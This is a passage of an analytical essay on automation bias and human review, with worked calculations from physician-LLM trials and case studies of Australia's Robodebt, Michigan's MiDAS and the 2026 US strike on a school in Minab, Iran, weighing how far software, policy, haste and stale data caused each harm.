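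A more realistic test took the signal from other models. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors trained in AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, with errors planted in three. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and a score averaged from three models of different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light is both a second source and a display of confidence, and the doctors saw it alongside the benchmark figure, so the trial can't show which part helped.

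Citations can work like a confidence label. When Chanda and colleagues tested CORA with 46 doctors, each doctor answered a question alone, then saw CORA's answer with its sources and judged whether the sources supported it. In 48 cases, the doctor's first answer was right and CORA's was wrong. Doctors kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that no source supported CORA, but in only 8 of the 23 where they judged that at least one did. The difference is large, though the numbers are small and support was not randomly assigned. A cited source lets a doctor check CORA's answer, but it can also persuade a doctor to accept a wrong answer if the doctor misreads the source or the source itself is wrong.

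### Review capacity

Review also takes time. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors with the model averaged 519 seconds per case and those without it averaged 565, or about six or seven cases an hour. Checking an address takes less time, and reviewing a disputed debt may take much more.

Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases an hour and refers 10% of them to human reviewers, who need nine minutes for each. The 100 referrals create 900 minutes of work every hour, enough for 15 reviewers. If the organisation employs only three, either they spend 1.8 minutes on each case, or they review 20 cases an hour properly and the backlog grows by 80 an hour. Slowing the system to 200 cases an hour would let three reviewers keep up, but it would sacrifice most of the speed that made automation attractive.

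The review load can also rise when the evidence gets thinner. In the video experiment, the same threshold rejected 36.3% of questions with the full set of frames and 46.3% with six, which gives reviewers 28% more questions to handle. An organisation that plans its staffing from ordinary weeks will be short of reviewers when a data feed fails. Its managers may then be tempted to lower the threshold, which lets more errors through when the evidence is already thin.

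AI support for the reviewers doesn't necessarily save time. *AI Consilium* describes a later trial in which doctors using GPT-4 scored higher on questions about patient care but took longer.

### When review improves the result

For the person waiting, an abstention can be as bad as an error, because someone entitled to a benefit goes without it while the file sits in a queue. Abstentions are also more common for some kinds of cases than others. With six frames and a threshold of 0.71, the video model answered 81% of descriptive questions but only 40% of those about causes or the order of events. A benefits system that abstains on unusual files will make people with irregular work or foreign documents wait longest.

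Whether review is worth the wait depends on two rates. Let e be the system's error rate, r the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of its right outputs that the reviewer turns into wrong ones. The error rate after review is

e(1 − r) + (1 − e)f,

which is an improvement only if r/f is greater than (1 − e)/e. The more accurate the system, the harder it is for a reviewer to add anything.

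In the counts that Chanda and colleagues published, doctors were right in 70.8% of 736 decisions on their own and in 82.6% after seeing CORA's answers. They corrected 110 of their own errors and gave up 23 right answers. This is a clear gain for the doctors, but the counts also imply that CORA alone was right in 644 of the decisions, or 87.5%. The doctors ended with the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases where CORA was wrong (r = 0.34) and with a wrong one in 67 of the 644 where it was right (f = 0.10). The ratio of r to f is about 3.2. At CORA's error rate of 12.5%, it would have to exceed 7 for the doctors' review to improve on CORA's own accuracy.

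*AI Consilium* reports the same pattern in a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues. Doctors did better with the model than with conventional resources, whether they saw its output before or after forming their own opinion, but doctors using the model did not necessarily do better than the model alone.

These comparisons assume that reviewers check every case. If a trigger instead selects cases in which the system is wrong 40% of the time, the ratio only has to exceed 1.5, and reviewers with the same two rates would reduce the error rate from 40% to about 33%. Such cases are probably harder for people too, so reviewers may do worse on them unless they have something the system lacked, such as a recent photograph or the chance to call someone or examine the patient.

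## Three cases: Robodebt, MiDAS and the Minab strike

Robodebt in Australia and MiDAS in Michigan were government systems that looked for benefit debts and fraud by comparing income records. Both did harm without machine learning or a stated probability. In the Minab strike, American missiles hit an Iranian school that a military database still listed as a military site. Courts and official reviews have established most of the facts about the two benefit systems, but the causes of the Minab strike are still disputed.

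### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services compared the earnings welfare recipients had reported with those their employers had reported to the tax office. A person's benefit for a fortnight depends on income in that fortnight, so recipients reported every two weeks. The tax office typically had a single total for the year. To compare the two, the department spread the annual total evenly over 26 fortnights.

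Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, at A$2,000 a fortnight, then loses her job and lives on benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights. She correctly reports that she is earning nothing. Averaging spreads her earnings evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each. Under a simplified benefit rule, she receives A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100. On an income of A$1,000 she would be entitled to only A$50, so the program finds an overpayment of A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights and bills her for A$5,850 that she does not owe.

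Every number in her tax record was right, but the record did not show when she earned the money, and annual totals from other years would not have shown it either. If she had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year and concealed it while on benefits, the bill would have been correct. If she had earned the whole A$26,000 during the 13 fortnights on benefits, she would have owed A$6,500. The annual total is the same in both of these cases and in her actual history, so no calculation from that total can distinguish them.

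The department's system sent a letter asking the recipient to confirm or correct the earnings. If the recipient did not reply, or could not supply details, the system calculated a debt from the averaged figure. Some people never received the letter because they had moved. Others no longer had payslips from jobs they had held years earlier. The debt notice gave an amount but no probability, which implied 100% confidence.

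Before Robodebt, officers examined about 20,000 discrepancies a year and normally asked the recipient or the employer for details before raising a debt. Automation removed this enquiry and increased the number of cases. In late 2016, the department said it was starting about 20,000 cases a week, roughly 52 times the earlier rate.

In May 2020, the government announced that it would refund 470,000 debts. When the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in June 2021, it recorded that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The settlement added A$112 million to the refunds, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

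These figures count debts that had no proper legal basis, but they aren't an error rate, because some of the people concerned did owe money. Deanna Amato's case shows how inaccurate a debt could be. She challenged hers in the Federal Court in 2019, after the government had taken her tax refund to pay it. The department then obtained her actual fortnightly earnings, and the debt fell from about A$2,750 to less than A$2. That November, the government conceded in her case that averaged income alone could not establish a debt.

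Several checks had failed by then. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that the proposed averaging was inconsistent with social security law. The proposal still went to cabinet without a warning that the law would have to change. From March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging did not prove a debt. The department did not appeal. Because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, other recipients could not easily learn of his rulings.

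The Commonwealth Ombudsman examined Robodebt in 2017 and concluded that the debts were accurate on the information available to the department. That conclusion overlooks the main weakness. The information did not show when people had earned their money, so a program can apply its formula perfectly and still produce a false debt.

The Royal Commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". It heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

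In Robodebt's first phase, from July 2015, compliance officers raised debts from averaged income by hand, so they could make the same error as the later program. The department had also averaged incomes in some cases before the scheme began. Without automation, the averaging rule would still have produced false debts, though far fewer of them. If the department had used the program only to choose files and left officers to collect payslips, the incomplete tax records would have done little harm.

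### MiDAS

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) began handling unemployment claims in October 2013. Until August 2015, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency let it decide some fraud accusations without human involvement. The federal appeals court that covers Michigan described the process in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* in 2019.

MiDAS compared claimants' reports with employers' reports to find differences. Employers reported earnings by the quarter, and the system could spread them evenly over the weeks, much as Robodebt spread income over fortnights. Suppose a man earns $5,200 in the first four weeks of a quarter, loses his job and claims benefits for the other nine weeks. Averaging his earnings over all 13 weeks gives $400 a week, so he appears to have hidden $400 in each week of his claim.

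The system then sent him multiple-choice questions, including one about whether he had intentionally given false information to obtain benefits. If he didn't respond within ten days, the system found that he had committed fraud. It often put the questions in an online account that people had no reason to check once they had stopped claiming benefits.

Fraud requires intent, and a failure to answer is weak evidence of intent. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 people with mismatched records are guilty of fraud, and 90% of the guilty don't answer. Suppose 60% of the innocent don't answer either, many because they never saw the questions. Then 90 guilty people and 540 innocent people don't answer, so only 14% of the people the system accuses are guilty. The missing answer multiplies the odds of guilt by just 1.5, but the system treats it as conclusive.

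These numbers are invented, but the true error rate was similar. In December 2016 the agency reported that 93% of the 22,427 automated findings it had reviewed were wrong. In a fuller review, finished in 2017, the agency found that 85% of the 40,195 findings the system had made alone were wrong, as were 44% of another 22,589 in which staff had taken some part. These rates imply about 44,000 false findings of fraud, or 70% of the total.

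If each fully automated finding is treated as an answer with a confidence of 1, the expected calibration error is 0.85. Some claimants wrongly found to have committed fraud may still have owed money, since people can be overpaid through an honest mistake. But a fraud finding brought a penalty of up to four times the disputed amount, on top of repayment and interest, and the agency could take the money from wages and tax refunds. Even if the agency had considered a false accusation no worse than a missed fraud, it should have required a probability of fraud above 50%.

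Claimants could appeal, but appealing depended on the notices, which many of them had not seen. The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in August 2015, after claimants sued. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek money from the state for due process violations, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement that year.

The two error rates in the 2017 review give an unusually direct indication of how much error automation added. If the 40,195 automated cases had gone through the partly manual process, with its 44% error rate, there would have been about 16,500 fewer false accusations. The comparison is imperfect because the cases that reached staff may have been easier or harder to judge, and staff might have closed some of the automated cases without any finding. Adding a person also did not fix the process, since 44% of the findings were still wrong.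 Staff worked with the same mismatched records, and missing answers could mislead them too.

### The Minab strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. Counts of the dead differ. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) gave Iran's count as 168 or more, while The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175. In September, The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* cited Iranian officials as saying that more than 150 people died, including around 120 schoolchildren. Bloomberg counted at least 123 children among the dead.

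The American government first tried to blame Iran. Weapons analysts then identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

The Pentagon has been investigating the strike since March but has not published its report. In mid-October, officials said the report had been nearly complete for months and that the Pentagon planned to withhold it until at least after the November elections (The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). On 22 November, the Russian regional site 72news.ru still described the causes as undisclosed (*Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии*, 2026).

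The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation from September 2026, for which more than two dozen current and former officials spoke anonymously. Newspapers in several countries have repeated its findings, so their reports and Bloomberg's count as one source.

The Minab school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. Commercial satellite images show walls and separate entrances dividing it from the compound by 2017, and painted walls, a football pitch and play markings in 2018, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School In Minab*. The main American targeting database still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

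An intelligence analyst had noticed the changes in 2019. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that the analyst flagged them in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. For almost seven years, the military had evidence that contradicted its target record, in a place where the people choosing targets would not see it.

The New York Times reported in June that targeting officials had used seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the commercial images, because a picture taken seven years before the strike would date from 2019, after the pitch and walls had appeared. The officials may have used an older or less detailed picture, or failed to recognise what it showed. If the picture showed the changes, its age alone cannot explain the mistake.

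The published accounts give no probability for the database entry. Suppose planners had given the listing a 98% chance of being right (odds of 49 to 1). If an analyst's note of this kind is nine times as likely when a site has changed use as when it hasn't, the note lowers the odds to 5.4 to 1, or 84%. An independent image of a playground, if equally strong as evidence, would then lower the probability to 38%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a single modest warning should have stopped the strike until someone had checked again.

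A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had also relied on intelligence, which it had not adequately verified, that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. If so, planners had a reason to attack besides the old classification, and correcting the database might not have prevented the strike. The mission found no evidence of military use of the school. In its view, the United States knew of a substantial risk that it was attacking a civilian building and acted recklessly.

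**The role of AI.** The American military used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff plan attacks. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. The Decoder reports that Maven included Claude, Anthropic's language model, and that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. By contrast, heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* describes an account in which outdated data and an accelerated, software-supported process were to blame, and no language model was responsible.

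Berliner Zeitung's *Palantir-KI Maven* reports that the old classification entered Maven along with other potential targets, and that the site was among those recommended for the first day. This doesn't establish that an AI system chose the school. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike in Iran* makes the same distinction, and notes that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said humans kept final authority over what to attack.

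Bloomberg's sources blame overreliance on AI, saying that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Berliner Zeitung adds that it is unclear why they expected this. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, Palantir denied that supplying accurate data or spotting gaps in the intelligence was its job, and said that nothing pointed to a failure of its software.

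Both statements can be true, because software can contribute to an error while working as its maker intended. If Maven did not check the age or consistency of a record, the lack of a warning was no evidence that the record was sound. Staff who took it as reassurance would have made an omission error, a form of automation bias.

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that these had already found some anomalies. This supports some experts' view that an automated cross-check could have caught the error, but doesn't prove it, because a program can compare only the records it can reach, and the 2019 note was in an unconnected system. A program that compared old satellite pictures with recent ones might have caught the error without the note.

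**Human checks.** According to Berliner Zeitung, intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, target planners, lawyers and commanders all had some part in reviewing the site. Even several reviewers can miss the same error if they all rely on the same outdated entry.

Anonymous sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* defend the software and blame people for the faulty information. Semafor notes that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military unless they compared current satellite photographs with older ones. Military experts told the outlet it was unclear whether anyone had asked for such a comparison. This account is consistent with Bloomberg's on the origin of the error but gives less weight to what staff expected of Maven. Anonymous officials may have an interest in shifting blame towards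 the software or away from it, and outsiders cannot check either account because the report is unpublished.

Another check, review by civilian harm mitigation teams, had largely disappeared. These teams were meant to map civilian life around a target and suggest less dangerous ways to attack. No member of such a team reviewed the Minab site, officials told Bloomberg. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended the programme behind this work in 2025. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme's policies would almost certainly have reduced harm to civilians over the following year. Several of these officials may have worked on the programme or supported it, but looking for civilians near the target could have revealed a school with a marked playground.

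The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In earlier conflicts, staff could take hours to prepare a proposed target list. Maven reduced much of that work to minutes. Berliner Zeitung reported that staff had only days for work that had previously taken weeks or months. Officials told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming attack had shortened the time for finalising targets.

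Suppose an analyst needs one hour to find a recent picture of a site and compare it with the database entry. Checking 1,000 targets would take 1,000 hours, or one working week for 25 analysts. If the real task is similar, the military had enough analysts for the check, but the schedule or commanders' priorities prevented it. Even if 99% of the entries were right, about ten would be wrong, so skipping the check for the whole list would carry a high risk of hitting at least one site by mistake.

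The United States has made similar mistakes without an AI system like Maven. In 1999 it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade while trying to hit a Yugoslav arms agency. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that the agency had used a flawed method to locate its target, and that databases meant to prevent such errors lacked the embassy's current address. The embassy had moved three years earlier. An intelligence officer had doubts about the target, but his warnings did not stop the attack.

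*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) cites a 2015 American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people and a 2021 American strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians. These cases show that people can misidentify targets without AI, but not how often they would do so when preparing 1,000 targets in a few days. Without Maven, the military might have attacked fewer sites on the first day, or might have worked through the same old entries by hand in the same few days. The school could have remained a target in either case.

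*AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a post on the law blog Opinio Juris, takes a position between the two sides. It argues that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence, but that such systems amplify existing failures by changing the conditions in which people make military and legal judgements. The reported reduction in preparation time from hours to minutes fits this argument. Testing it would require information on how thoroughly staff checked each site before and after Maven arrived, which the military has not published.

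### Comparing the causes

The table compares how well the evidence supports several explanations in each case. These explanations can overlap, since a policy can require haste that software makes possible.

| Explanation | Robodebt | MiDAS | Minab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation removed a useful check | Strong: the system stopped most enquiries to employers | Strong: fully automated findings were wrong about twice as often | Disputed: people reviewed the target but may have expected software to find errors |
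| Automation increased the number of actions | Strong: cases rose from 20,000 a year to 20,000 a week | Plausible: the system made 40,195 findings alone | Plausible: Maven sped up the preparation of targets |
| Policy caused the error | Strong: the government chose averaging despite legal advice | Strong: the agency let missing answers count as fraud | Moderate: the government ended the civilian harm programme |
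| Haste or staffing caused the error | Secondary: the agency avoided the cost of individual enquiries | Uncertain | Strong, but mainly from anonymous officials |
| The burden of proof was on the wrong side | Strong | Strong | Plausible: the old classification stood unless someone challenged it |

MiDAS provides the best evidence that automation itself turned bad data into harm, because the agency reviewed findings made with and without human involvement over the same period. The error rate was 85% without human involvement and 44% with it. Differences between the cases may explain part of that gap, but probably not all of it. The agency's rules about missing answers explain the remaining 44% better than automation does.

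Robodebt produced false debts because its policy was to average incomes, and automation was much of the reason there were so many. Officers who averaged incomes by hand made the same kind of error. Senior officials had advice from the government's own lawyers identifying the problem, and the government went ahead anyway, so a clearer display of uncertainty on a clerk's screen would not necessarily have stopped it.

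The evidence about automation's role is weakest for Minab. Linking the 2019 note to the targeting database would have required more integration between computer systems, and perhaps more automation. The stale classification, the short schedule and the missing civilian harm review could have caused the strike without any AI. If the officials who spoke to Bloomberg are right about how much staff trusted Maven, the software still contributed by giving people a reason not to check.

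The burden of proof connects the three cases more closely than the technology does. Australian benefit recipients had to find old payslips, and Michigan claimants had to answer questions they might never have seen. Nobody at the school in Minab could challenge its classification, so only the military could have corrected the error before the attack. A manual office can also treat a record as right until someone disproves it, but its staff usually have to open each file before acting, whereas the automated benefit systems could act on thousands of records that nobody had opened.
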